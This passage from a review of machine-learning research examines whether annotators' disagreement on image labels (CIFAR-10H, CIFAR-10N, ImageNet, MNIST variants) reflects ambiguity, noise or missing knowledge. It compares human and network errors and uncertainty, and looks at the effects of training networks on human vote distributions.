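Many of these "errors" are not clear mistakes, however. The table shows what the workers decided about them.

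| Workers' verdict | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The network's suggestion is right | 1,428 | 18 |
| Both labels are right | 597 | 0 |
| Neither label is right | 293 | 4 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 | 32 |
| Total | 2,916 | 54 |

In CIFAR-10, the workers agreed on a better label for 18 pictures and could not agree on 32, so most of these pictures may be ambiguous or unfamiliar rather than mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues warn that a correction can be wrong even when all five workers support it.

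Wrong labels distort error counts but not vote entropy, which doesn't depend on the recorded label. If a picture of a frog is labelled "cat", every annotator and network that recognises the frog is counted as wrong. A search for pictures that both people and networks get wrong will therefore return some mislabelled pictures that both classified correctly.

### Signal or noise

Researchers who collect labels for text have argued for years about whether to keep or remove disagreement between annotators. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty described it as a useful signal. According to Gala's summary of their article, disagreement about an example can reveal that a sentence is vague or that a worker is doing a bad job. Aroyo and Welty also warned that stricter guidelines increase agreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to make choices they may not believe in.

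*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes a strong case for this view. It counts a label as an error only if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction, and holds that researchers should not remove the remaining variation. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI-written answers. They disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports the same view with a statistical model that separates item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, and patterns of agreement between particular pairs of annotators. In its case study, on whether one sentence follows from another, some pairs consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, which random slips would not produce.

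For images, the best evidence for the view that annotator disagreement is signal rather than noise comes from CIFAR-10H. After Peterson and colleagues screened their workers, the remaining disagreement was concentrated on a minority of images and on categories that look alike.

The case for treating disagreement as noise is that the blurred animal really was either a cat or a dog. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides the true label, and reserves "signal" for tasks in which people must draw on their own beliefs and experiences, which naming an animal does not require. The careless batch in CIFAR-10N also shows what can happen if researchers trust every vote. *CROWDLAB* (2022), a method for combining labels, treats disagreement as noise and estimates the most likely correct label for each picture and how reliable each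 annotator is. *CROWDLAB* also describes the agreement in CIFAR-10H as unrealistically high for a typical dataset, so votes from less controlled projects probably contain more noise.

Both views fit some of the evidence, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises earlier research for choosing one or the other in advance. Schmarje and colleagues note that voting removes valid disagreement along with outlying mistakes. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to remove the mistakes and keep the valid disagreement, using a statistical model that takes account of annotators' backgrounds. The model filters out labels that look like spam but keeps differences that are consistent among people from the same background. It recovered the true answers better than ordinary voting did, but the data were artificial.

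*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asks annotators to explain each label they give and then, in a second round, to judge whether the labels and explanations are valid. The paper develops this method for sentences, but it could work for pictures too. Someone who called the blurred animal a dog might say that the muzzle is long, and others could check whether it is.

Even if all noise were removed, the remaining disagreement would not be a measure of ambiguity. If half the annotators always call a lynx a house cat, their disagreement with the other half is consistent and they can explain it, so it counts as signal in every sense above. But it comes from missing knowledge. The signal view therefore establishes that disagreement has causes worth studying, but not that it measures aleatoric uncertainty.

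### Five changes that tell the sources apart

Each source of disagreement should respond to a different change in the experiment. Researchers could take a few hundred pictures that divided annotators, collect new votes on them to remove any picture selected by chance, and then randomly assign new annotators to the conditions in the table.

| Change | Result to look for | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
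| Repeat: show people the same pictures weeks later | They change their own answers | Wavering or slips |
| Pay: reward correct answers and check attention | People agree more | Slips and lack of effort |
| Reword: define the categories, and allow several labels or "unsure" | People agree more, or choose the same set of labels | An unclear question |
| Train: teach the relevant cues, with feedback | People become more accurate | Missing knowledge |
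| Enlarge: show the full-size original | People agree on the correct label | Detail lost from the small picture, or cues in it that people overlooked |

The researchers should change pay and wording first, because these changes are cheap and training would be wasted on people who are not paying attention or misunderstand the question. They would also need to make several changes at once for some groups, because one change may affect how well another works. For example, better pay may make people look longer, and people who look longer may benefit more from training.

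For the repeated pictures, researchers should compare how often annotators contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. The rewards and the training both require pictures with known correct labels.

It would be useful to test two kinds of enlargement. Stretching the 32-by-32 picture over more of the screen only makes it easier to view, whereas showing the original photograph adds the missing detail. If people still disagree about a full-size lynx, the small picture was not the problem, and they need to learn what a lynx looks like. If they agree at once that the full-size animal is a cat, they know enough about cats and dogs in general, and either the thumbnail lost the decisive detail or they failed to use the detail that remained. Training people on thumbnails would help find out which. If motivated people with a clear question and good training still do no better than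 the odds allow, ambiguity is the best remaining explanation.

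## Whether people and networks find the same images hard

People and networks could find the same images hard because of either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, so an overlap would not prove the aleatoric explanation. A lack of overlap would count against it, though, because neither people nor networks can use information that is missing from an image.

### Easy and impossible photographs

Different networks mostly struggle with the same images. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) gave the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set to eleven networks chosen to be as different as possible. For example, one had first learned from unlabelled pictures and another from pictures with captions. They call a photograph "trivial" if at least ten of the networks classified it correctly, and "impossible" if at least ten got it wrong. Of the photographs,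 46.0% were trivial and 11.5% were impossible.

They also trained another thirteen similar networks, changing one or more details each time, such as the order of the training pictures. These networks were right about 69% of the time. All thirteen were right on 48.2% of the photographs, and all thirteen were wrong on 14.3%. If every photograph were equally hard and the networks' errors were independent, those figures would be only 0.8% and about one in four million. Changing the network design altered the errors about as little as the tiny random variations in a graphics card's arithmetic did.

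When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible photographs, error consistency fell to around zero for many pairs of networks. Part of this fall was inevitable, because they had removed the photographs on which the networks agreed. Still, the fall suggests that networks resemble each other mainly because some photographs are easy or hard for all of them.

Meding and colleagues conclude that wrong labels explain little of this pattern. That is clearly true of the trivial photographs, but their own counts are consistent with a larger role among the impossible ones. A wrong label makes a photograph impossible for networks without making it hard to recognise. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues, networks had flagged 5,440 ImageNet labels as doubtful. Of these, 2,643 belong to photographs that were neither trivial nor impossible, leaving 2,797 for the other two groups. Few of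 those can belong to trivial photographs, because a label was flagged when a network confidently predicted a different one. If nearly all belong to impossible photographs, almost half of the 5,750 impossible photographs had a doubtful label. The share with labels that are actually wrong is probably smaller, because workers confirmed an error in only about half of all the flagged labels.

The same counts give some evidence about ambiguity. Five workers checked each flagged label, and they were not unanimous on 4,424 photographs, 1,945 of them in the middle group. Meding and colleagues note that those 1,945 are only 9% of the middle group, about the same as the rate for the whole set, so ambiguity does not seem to be what makes networks differ. But the remaining 2,479 could make up as much as 43% of the impossible photographs. Although the comparison is unfair because workers never saw the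 unflagged photographs, it is a reason to look for ambiguity among the images that every network gets wrong.

People can tell which images are very easy or very hard for networks. Meding and colleagues showed nine people 149 pairs of photographs. In each pair, all the networks had classified one photograph correctly and the other incorrectly. The participants picked the one that was easier for a network 81% of the time on average, and the least accurate participant did so 72% of the time. This is the best evidence that people and networks find the same images hard, but it is indirect because the participants judged what would be hard for a network, which may differ from what they would have found hard themselves. Seven of the nine also already knew something about such networks, and the pairs included no images that only some of the networks had classified correctly.

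In a second experiment, eight people described 300 photographs. The networks' average accuracy was 64% on photographs with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. It was 61% when the objects looked normal and 34% when their position, size or angle was very odd. In a crowded photograph, it is unclear which object to name, and an odd angle is hard for a network that has rarely seen it. Both problems can occur when no object could be two different things, although Meding and colleagues didn't ask whether any could.

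The easiest categories for one of the networks include the earthstar (a fungus), the limpkin (a wading bird) and the Leonberg (a breed of dog), which would not be the easiest for most people. The hardest include the ladle, the spatula and the letter opener. "Sunglass" and "notebook computer" are also among the hardest, but that is because ImageNet has a near-duplicate category for each. About 60% of the bird photographs were trivial for the eleven networks, compared with 20% of those of tools, containers and similar objects. A network trained on hundreds of labelled limpkins can identify them better than most annotators, who are much more familiar with everyday objects such as spatulas.

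### How often people and networks make the same errors

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* provides a more direct test by comparing people's answers with those of thirteen networks. The networks were trained on the carelessly assigned CIFAR-10N labels and tested on 10,000 other pictures from the same collection. They got 84.5% to 90.0% of these right, compared with about 82% for individual annotators.

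The paper also calculates how accurate each pair would be if an answer counted as correct whenever either member was right. Subtracting this figure from 100% gives the share of images that both got wrong. The table compares that share with the share expected if their errors were unrelated. The first network in each pair is an ordinary one with an accuracy of 85.0%.

| Pair | Both wrong, if errors were unrelated | Both wrong, observed | Error consistency |
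|---|---|---|---|
| Network and one annotator | 2.7% | 4.2% | 0.11 |
| Network and the majority of three annotators | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.14 |
| Two networks | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.56 |

The network and the annotator share about 1.5 times as many errors as expected by chance, and the two networks share about five times as many. The researchers chose the second network because it was correct on the most images that the first got wrong, so the errors of most other pairs of networks probably overlap even more. Networks still resembled each other more than they resembled people when the researchers trained them on different annotators' labels or used different designs.

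Annotators' careless mistakes hide some of the overlap between the images that people and networks find hard, because they can happen on any image, including those that networks find easy. Taking the majority answer of three annotators removes many of these mistakes, and the measured overlap then rises from 1.5 to 2.1 times the chance level. With only three unscreened annotators per image, some mistakes remain, so the true overlap is probably higher.

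The paper's main finding is that people and networks both did worse on pictures that people took longer to label or disagreed about more, but people's accuracy hardly changed with the number of networks that classified a picture correctly. A straight line fitted to people's accuracy rose only from 68% on pictures that no network got right to 76% on pictures that all of them did, a slope of 0.08. When pictures were sorted by the networks' confidence instead, the slope was 0.11. For the networks, both slopes were 1.00.

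This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks. The line for the networks fits perfectly and passes through zero to fifteen decimal places, as it would if a quantity were compared with itself, so its slope of 1.00 is probably not a finding. The lines for people fit poorly. They never rise above 76% and 81%, although the annotators' average accuracy was about 82%, so people must have done better on the easiest pictures than the lines imply. Their accuracy therefore depends more on network difficulty than the slopes suggest. The measures of human difficulty also come from CIFAR-10H and those of network difficulty from CIFAR-10N, which used different pictures and different people.

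Some asymmetry would still make sense, because people will have no trouble with pictures that are hard only because of gaps in the networks' own knowledge. People were right about two thirds of the time on the pictures that all thirteen networks got wrong, so those errors mostly came from something the networks lacked.

*CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018) offers a cleaner comparison, because people and networks classified the same 10,000 test pictures. Six of the sixty students classified each picture, with no time limit. All six were right on 7,929 pictures and all six were wrong on 29. The students averaged 93.9% accuracy. If their errors had fallen at random, all six would have been right on only about 6,900 pictures, and almost certainly no picture would have been misclassified by all six. So people's errors, like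 those of networks, concentrate on certain pictures.

The counts below follow from the accuracies that Ho-Phuoc gives for three networks. Two of them trained on pictures with a random patch hidden.

| Network | Errors on the 7,929 pictures that all six people got right | Errors on the other 2,071 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 206 | 261 |
| Trained with hidden patches | 167 | 215 |
| Wider, trained with hidden patches | 108 | 196 |

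The best network was wrong on 1.4% of the pictures that all six people recognised and on 9.5% of the rest, so it was about seven times as likely to be wrong when at least one person had failed to recognise the picture. Yet more than a third of its errors were on pictures that all six people recognised.

From the first network to the last, errors fell by almost half on pictures that everyone recognised but by only a quarter on the others. We would expect this if errors on the pictures everyone recognised come from missing knowledge and some errors on the others come from ambiguity. But networks might also just need more training to classify pictures that are hard for people, and three networks are too few to show where the improvement would stop.

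Ho-Phuoc emphasises that networks beat people on the hardest pictures. This is partly because he defined the hardest pictures by people's errors. On the 29 that nobody recognised, people score zero by definition, so a network can only do as well or better. The best network did better, classifying some of these pictures correctly. Ho-Phuoc observes that they mostly involve confusion between similar animals, such as cats and dogs, and that blur or noise does not seem to be the main problem. The pixels may therefore contain cues that all six people missed. The network may also have matched a test picture to a similar one in the training set, a possibility Ho-Phuoc raises.

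### Weak correlations

Errors are a crude measure of difficulty, because a person or network can be unsure and still be right. Several studies therefore test whether networks are least certain about the images that people disagree about most. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) correlated six estimates of a network's uncertainty with the entropy of people's votes. The highest correlation was 0.005 on CIFAR-10N, 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise and only 16 categories.

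The correlations in the first two collections were weak but statistically significant, so Mendes and colleagues, who had expected a strong correlation, are too pessimistic about those collections when they conclude that there is no clear one. The result for CIFAR-10N probably reflects the votes more than the networks. Each picture had three votes, so vote entropy could take only three values, and it depended heavily on which workers labeled a batch.

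On CIFAR-10H pictures that only the network got wrong, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's was at most 0.05 for every method. On pictures that people got wrong, it was between 0.20 and 0.32 for five of the six methods. Both groups may have been small, but the pattern suggests that a network's uncertainty has little to do with people's when only the network finds a picture hard.

Mendes and colleagues assume that missing knowledge explains little of people's disagreement, because the pictures show everyday objects such as cars and airplanes. This is reasonable for telling a car from an airplane, but not a deer from a horse in a small picture. They concede that votes measure only total uncertainty.

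Singh and Pakrashi found similar results with eight networks of three designs. The rank correlation between a single network's uncertainty and people's vote entropy was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H, and between 0.41 and 0.55 on the faces in FER+. Averaging over networks did little to raise the correlation.

Low correlations are partly inevitable on CIFAR-10H because so many of its pictures are clear. Most of the 10,000 pictures received at most one or two stray votes, so their vote entropies differ mostly because of annotators' random slips, which no network's uncertainty could predict. A rank correlation gives the order of these nearly unanimous pictures as much weight as the difference between a clear picture and a divisive one. People disagree far more about the facial expressions in FER+, so chance affects their ranking less, which may be one reason the correlations are higher there.

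People and networks agree more about which categories are hard than about which images are hard. Singh and Pakrashi report that the categories fall in the same order for both, from most to least disagreement. In Ho-Phuoc's experiment, cats were the hardest category for the students and for all five networks he tested. Averaging over hundreds of pictures removes most of the noise in the votes, but it also hides differences in difficulty between pictures of cats. The shared difficulty with cats could come from aleatoric uncertainty, if cats look ambiguous at this size, or from epistemic uncertainty, if they take more knowledge to recognise.

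Singh and Pakrashi also looked at only the CIFAR-10H pictures on which the networks' average confidence was above 95%, which made up 84% of the set. The average disagreement score among people was still 0.057 on these pictures, and Singh and Pakrashi take this as a sign that confident networks overlook ambiguity. But a score of 0.057 corresponds to only one or two stray votes out of 51. The averages imply a score of about 0.17 for the other 16% of the pictures, or about seven stray votes. So people did disagree more, on average, about the pictures on which the networks were less confident.

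### The half of CIFAR-10H on which only people disagree

In that study, 50.4% of CIFAR-10H pictures got the same label from all eight networks but not from all annotators. Singh and Pakrashi call these cases a critical failure because the networks agree on pictures that people find ambiguous.

| | Networks agree | Networks disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 3,310 | 255 | 3,565 |
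| People divided | 5,044 | 1,391 | 6,435 |

A picture counts as dividing people if even one of about 51 annotators chose a different label. Accidental errors in 2% of labels would be enough to reduce the share of pictures with unanimous labels to the observed 36%, so the 50.4% could arise even if no picture were ambiguous.

People are divided on 64% of the pictures, and the networks agree on 84%. If people's disagreement were unrelated to the networks', about 54% of the pictures would divide people but not the networks. The observed 50.4% is only slightly lower, so it provides very little evidence about whether networks tend to disagree on pictures that people find ambiguous.

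In the rest of the table, the networks disagree on 21.6% of the pictures that divide people and 7.2% of those that don't. If every divided vote came from random slips, these two percentages would be the same. The threefold difference means that some of the pictures that divide people are also harder for networks.

A rough model shows how strong the connection could be. Suppose 20% of the pictures are hard for people and never get a unanimous vote, while the other 80% are clear and each annotator has a 1.6% chance of mislabeling any one of them. About 36% of all pictures would then get unanimous votes, which matches the observed share. Suppose also that the networks disagree on 7.2% of the clear pictures, whether or not an annotator mislabeled them. To match the overall rate of disagreement observed, the networks would have to disagree on about 54% of the hard pictures. That figure would be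 38% if 30% of the pictures were hard, and 85% if 12% were, which is the share that Battleday and colleagues placed in their two upper bands of entropy.

Real slips aren't spread quite so evenly, since people slip more easily between similar categories, and the model can't be used to determine which share is right. But it shows that the same counts are compatible with networks disagreeing about most of the pictures that are really hard for people. A better test would count only pictures with, say, ten or more dissenting votes, because slips alone almost never produce that many.

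The 5,044 pictures are also not hard for networks in the sense of causing errors, since most of the eight networks were wrong on only eight of them. Whatever divided the annotators did not stop the networks from predicting the recorded label, so these pictures are hard only for people, if at all.

Slips can't explain the disagreement about faces. With ten votes or fewer per face, a slip rate of 2% would leave at least 82% of the faces in FER+ with a unanimous vote, but only 28% had one. The networks disagreed on 53.5% of the faces that divided people and on 18.6% of the others. Their majority answer was wrong on 36% of the faces that divided both people and networks, and on 9% of those that divided only people. The overlap and its effect on errors are therefore easier to see where people disagree a lot. Chance in close votes may still account for some of these errors.

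### Models that combine pictures and text

Most of the networks so far are fairly small, choose from a short list of categories and learn from single labels, which push them towards confident answers even where people are divided. Vision-language models learn from text as well as pictures, so they might have picked up more of how people interpret a scene. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, tested thirteen such models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, a photograph of a man on a bench might leave open whether he is waiting for a friend. Five people judged each of 225 photographs.

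The median rank correlation between model and human uncertainty was 0.147, and only about half of the correlations were statistically significant. The median was 0.235 when a written caption replaced the photograph. These larger models did no better than the small classifiers did on CIFAR-10H, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Riedler and colleagues also cite a study of questions about pictures by Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in which even the best models struggled to match the distribution of people's answers.

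The models were less accurate on photographs that divided people, but this may partly reflect how the study defined the correct answer, which was whatever most of the five annotators chose. If people favour one answer by 60 to 40, most of a panel of five will choose the other answer about 32% of the time. Even a model that predicted people's preferences perfectly would therefore be less accurate on these photographs. Five votes also measure disagreement only roughly, which lowers the correlations.

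The models had serious difficulties that people did not share, matching the majority answer on only 45% to 62% of the photographs. When most people judged that the photograph contradicted the sentence, the models gave the same answer 4% to 42% of the time. A model that often misses contradictions will have low confidence, or high confidence in a wrong answer, for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

The same five people had judged the captions before they saw the photographs. Once they saw the photographs, disagreement fell for 63 of the items and rose for 85, with no clear change on average, even though a photograph usually shows more than its caption mentions. Riedler and colleagues suggest that a photograph can settle one question and introduce new details that people interpret differently. People also remained confident when they were split three to two. Their average confidence was 4.8 out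 of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous, so much of the disagreement was between people who each thought the answer was fairly clear.

### Images built to fool networks

Researchers can also create images that are hard only for networks. Changing the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice can make a network confidently label it a gibbon. When Ho-Phuoc added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, his best network's accuracy fell from 97% to 61%. A person who classified 1,000 of the noisy pictures got 90% right, so most of them still contained enough information to be recognized. Ho-Phuoc expects that networks trained on such pictures would do better, which would mean that the network's errors came from missing knowledge.

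"Fooling images" are patterns or coloured static that a network labels as an object, such as a robin or an electric guitar, often with a confidence above 99%. People see no particular object in them. No label is correct for these images, so the network is wrong to be confident in any label.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) questioned whether people see nothing in adversarial images. In the first of eight experiments, they showed 200 people 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another image. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When people had to choose from all 48 labels, about 90% of them still agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a better guide to a network's mistakes than researchers had assumed.

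Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data. The figure of about 90% is the share of participants who agreed with the network, and matching it on only two of the 48 images counted as agreement. By this method, participants who chose at random would show 45% agreement. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half or more. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one that the network labelled "chainlink fence" and that looked like a chainlink fence.

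In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that how often people agreed with the network depended on which other labels they could choose from. For example, the network labelled an image with a glowing orange curve "volcano". When the other options were also things that can have such a curve, like a lighter or a table lamp, people could no longer rule them out by colour or shape. On ten images of this kind, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared such features, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also generated new images that look like television static, and people agreed with the network on these no more often than chance.

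Firestone replied in the review that *eLife* published alongside the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. He argued that he and Zhou had only wanted to refute an earlier claim that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". To refute that, it is enough that most people beat chance, just as a diet on which 95% of people lose some weight isn't totally ineffective, even if they lose very little. This is a fair defence of the modest claim, but whether people and networks find the same images hard is a question of degree, and an average agreement of 10% is low.

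The last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues used fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labeled the same way with high confidence. Two networks picked at random agreed on an image more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were similar. An ensemble of these networks would have almost no aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty about these images, even though they don't depict anything.

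## What training on human label distributions shows

Networks are often confident about pictures that people label differently. One possible reason is that their training labels give only one answer for each picture, which hides any disagreement. Researchers can test this by training networks on the annotators' votes instead. If hidden disagreement is the cause, these networks should be less confident about those pictures.

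### Why majority labels teach certainty

Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss. For one picture and one label, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to that label. The loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 2.30 when q is 0.1.

Suppose the label for a blurred animal is drawn afresh each time the network sees the picture, and is "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. If the network gives "cat" a probability of q, its average loss is

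L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, so the best prediction is exactly 70/30. The average loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. If the label is always the majority answer, "cat", the loss is −ln q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1, so the same network learns to predict "cat" with certainty for the same picture.

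Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) state in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that, in general, the average loss equals the entropy of the votes plus the divergence, a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the vote shares. Training can't reduce the entropy, but it can reduce the divergence, which is zero only when the network's probabilities match the vote shares.

A network can receive the votes as a soft label, such as 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, or as a series of hard labels sampled from them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that both methods push the network in the same direction on average. If the network gives "cat" 0.9, each "cat" label pushes that number up with a strength of 0.1 and each "dog" label pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. Weighting these pushes by 0.7 and 0.3 gives a net downward push of 0.2, which is the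 distance from 0.9 to the soft label's 0.7.

This only works if the label for a picture keeps changing. An ordinary training set has one fixed label per picture, and a network that can memorise pictures will learn to predict that label with certainty, even if it was drawn at random from the votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh showed this on CIFAR-10H. When they sampled new labels for every pass through the training pictures, the loss against people's votes on other pictures was 0.50. It rose to 0.55 when they kept each sample for five passes and to 0.67 for fifty.

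### Eight networks trained on votes

Peterson and colleagues trained networks of eight architectures on the CIFAR-10H images, once with the original hard labels and once with the annotators' vote shares as soft labels. Soft labels gave higher accuracy for every architecture on every test set. On the 50,000 images that normally serve as CIFAR-10's training set, average accuracy was 83.5% with hard labels and 84.5% with soft labels. On a test set less similar to the training images, in which gazelles count as deer and zebras as horses, it was 49.4% with hard labels and 51.4% with soft labels.

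The loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the distant pictures, much more than the number of errors did. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right. This is roughly what we would expect if some pictures are ambiguous. Learning that a picture could show a cat or a dog makes a confident mistake less likely, even though it doesn't reveal which animal it is.

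In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on the usual 50,000 pictures and trained them further (*fine-tuned* them) on 9,000 of the CIFAR-10H pictures. They tested the networks on the remaining 1,000, and repeated this with different splits so that each picture was in the test group once. The table gives the results for VGG, one of the older designs.

| Labels used for fine-tuning | Loss against people's votes | Loss against the original labels |
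|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Original hard labels | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Blends of two pictures and their labels ("mixup") | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Average votes for the picture's category | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Votes for the picture, as a soft label | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Hard labels sampled from those votes | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Soft labels and sampled hard labels gave almost the same result, as the derivation predicts. No network's loss against the votes could reach zero, because the votes have an average entropy of about 0.15 to 0.17 in these units. Subtracting this entropy from the loss leaves the part that training could remove, which fell by about half, from just under 0.4 to just under 0.2.

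Fine-tuning on the votes also changed how networks responded to images altered to fool them. After a simple attack, the loss was roughly half as large for networks fine-tuned on votes, and accuracy was higher for five of the eight designs. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 0% or 1%, whichever labels the networks had learned from. Fine-tuning on the votes made the networks less confident in their wrong answers, but gave only limited protection against making them.

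### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

Peterson and colleagues compared the votes with CIFAR-10's original labels, some of which are wrong. Collecting fifty votes on a picture of a frog labelled "cat" records people's doubts but also corrects the label. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out that a network could benefit from the correction alone.

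To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues used small greyscale images of digits, about 3,000 handwritten ones from MNIST and about 2,500 synthetic ones from Ambiguous-MNIST. Each synthetic image was made by using a network to blend two digits, and its label came from the probabilities that another network gave to the result. Pavlovic and colleagues chose digits that ranged from easy to hard for a simple network, so hard digits are more common in their selection than in MNIST as a whole.

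They recruited 480 people in France, Germany and the United States through Prolific, and collected about six answers per picture. For each of the ten digits, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the picture showed it. The researchers turned each person's answers into probabilities, counting "unsure" as half a "yes" in one version and a full "yes" in another. In the first version, someone who said "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7 contributed two thirds to 1 and one third to 7. If someone said "no" to all ten digits, their answer counted towards an eleventh category, "not a digit". The researchers then averaged the probabilities from everyone who saw a picture to get its soft label.

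Pavlovic and colleagues then trained each of three small networks separately on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The change from original to majority labels shows the effect of relabelling, while the change from majority to soft labels shows the effect of adding information about doubt, since the top answer stays the same. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the new majority label counts as correct. Each range covers the three networks.

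| Test digits | Effect of relabelling | Further effect of soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Real, people unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Real, people divided | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, people unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, people divided | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Soft labels therefore still help after controlling for relabelling. On the real digits, the benefit was small compared with the variation between training runs, except on divisive digits for the two more capable networks. The relabelling column is harder to interpret for the synthetic digits. Their original labels were already soft, so switching to majority labels both changed the top answer for some digits and made all the labels hard.

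The effect on the networks' probabilities was larger. For LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks, the divergence from people's answers on divisive real digits was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. Switching from original to majority labels accounted for about a third of the improvement, though it changed only about 3% of the labels. Part of the reason may be the category "not a digit". It never appears in the original labels, so a network trained on them learns to give it almost no probability, which greatly increases the divergence on images where annotators chose it. On real digits that people agreed about, the divergence was about 0.18 with all three kinds of label.

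### A third of the synthetic digits

The majority human answer differed from the original top label for about 33% of the synthetic digits, so networks trained on the synthetic labels scored well only against those labels. On digits people disagreed on, LeNet's accuracy was 88% against the synthetic labels and 56% against the human majority.

However, a new majority label isn't always a correction. MNIST labels record the digit the writer meant, so 7 is still the right label for a 7 that most people read as a 1. Chance can also change the label of an ambiguous digit. If people are split 60/40 and ties are broken at random, a panel of six will favour the less common reading about a third of the time. About a third of the labels on very ambiguous digits could therefore change even if the old labels were a fair guess at what people see.

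Chance is a much weaker explanation where all six annotators agreed, since six people would rarely give the same answer for an ambiguous image. On the synthetic test digits with unanimous answers, one network's accuracy was 80% by the original labels and 96% by the annotators' labels, so the two sets of labels must differ on at least 16% of these digits. In those cases, every annotator chose the same digit, but the network that supplied the original labels had favoured a different one.

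Many synthetic digits were also easy for a network and hard for people. Pavlovic and colleagues built a synthetic training set of 1,738 digits, including at least 1,500 that a simple network had learned quickly and reliably from the synthetic labels. People were unanimous on only 19% of all the synthetic digits. Many of the others may be only slightly ambiguous, because one doubtful answer is enough to break unanimity among six annotators who can say "unsure". Still, the probabilities of the network that labelled the digits are a poor substitute for asking people which ones are ambiguous.

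### Whether any soft label would do

Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that human soft labels are most valuable as a *regulariser*, something that stops a network from fitting its training labels too closely. A regulariser need not contain information about people. *Label smoothing*, for example, moves a little probability from the labelled category evenly to the others. It moves the same amount for a sharp picture as for a blurred one. If smoothing worked as well as training on annotators' votes, we could learn nothing about ambiguity from the benefits of using those votes.

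Singh and colleagues experimented with 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to cover all levels of disagreement. Replacing majority labels with vote shares left accuracy at about 78% but cut the divergence from 0.60 to 0.41. They argue that the benefits are "not incidental regularization effects", but this result can't rule out regularisation because they didn't try artificial soft labels.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did make that comparison. They trained a network from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images, tested it on the other 2,000, and repeated this ten times for each kind of label. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the entropy of the network's predictions and the entropy of people's votes.

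| Training labels | Loss against people's votes | Accuracy | Correlation with vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.73 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.55 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Votes, as soft labels | 0.51 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| Votes, as sampled hard labels | 0.51 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

Much of the fall in loss can be achieved without human votes. Label smoothing achieved nearly half of it and mixup about 80%. Mixup also gave the highest accuracy, so a gain of one or two points in accuracy, like the one Peterson and colleagues found, is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about ambiguity.

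The last column is better evidence. Smoothing and mixup made the network less confident overall, but its uncertainty matched people's disagreement less well than when it was trained on majority labels. Only training on the votes improved the match. Regularisation alone can't easily explain that improvement, because the test pictures were new to the network and it had to predict from the pixels which ones people would disagree about.

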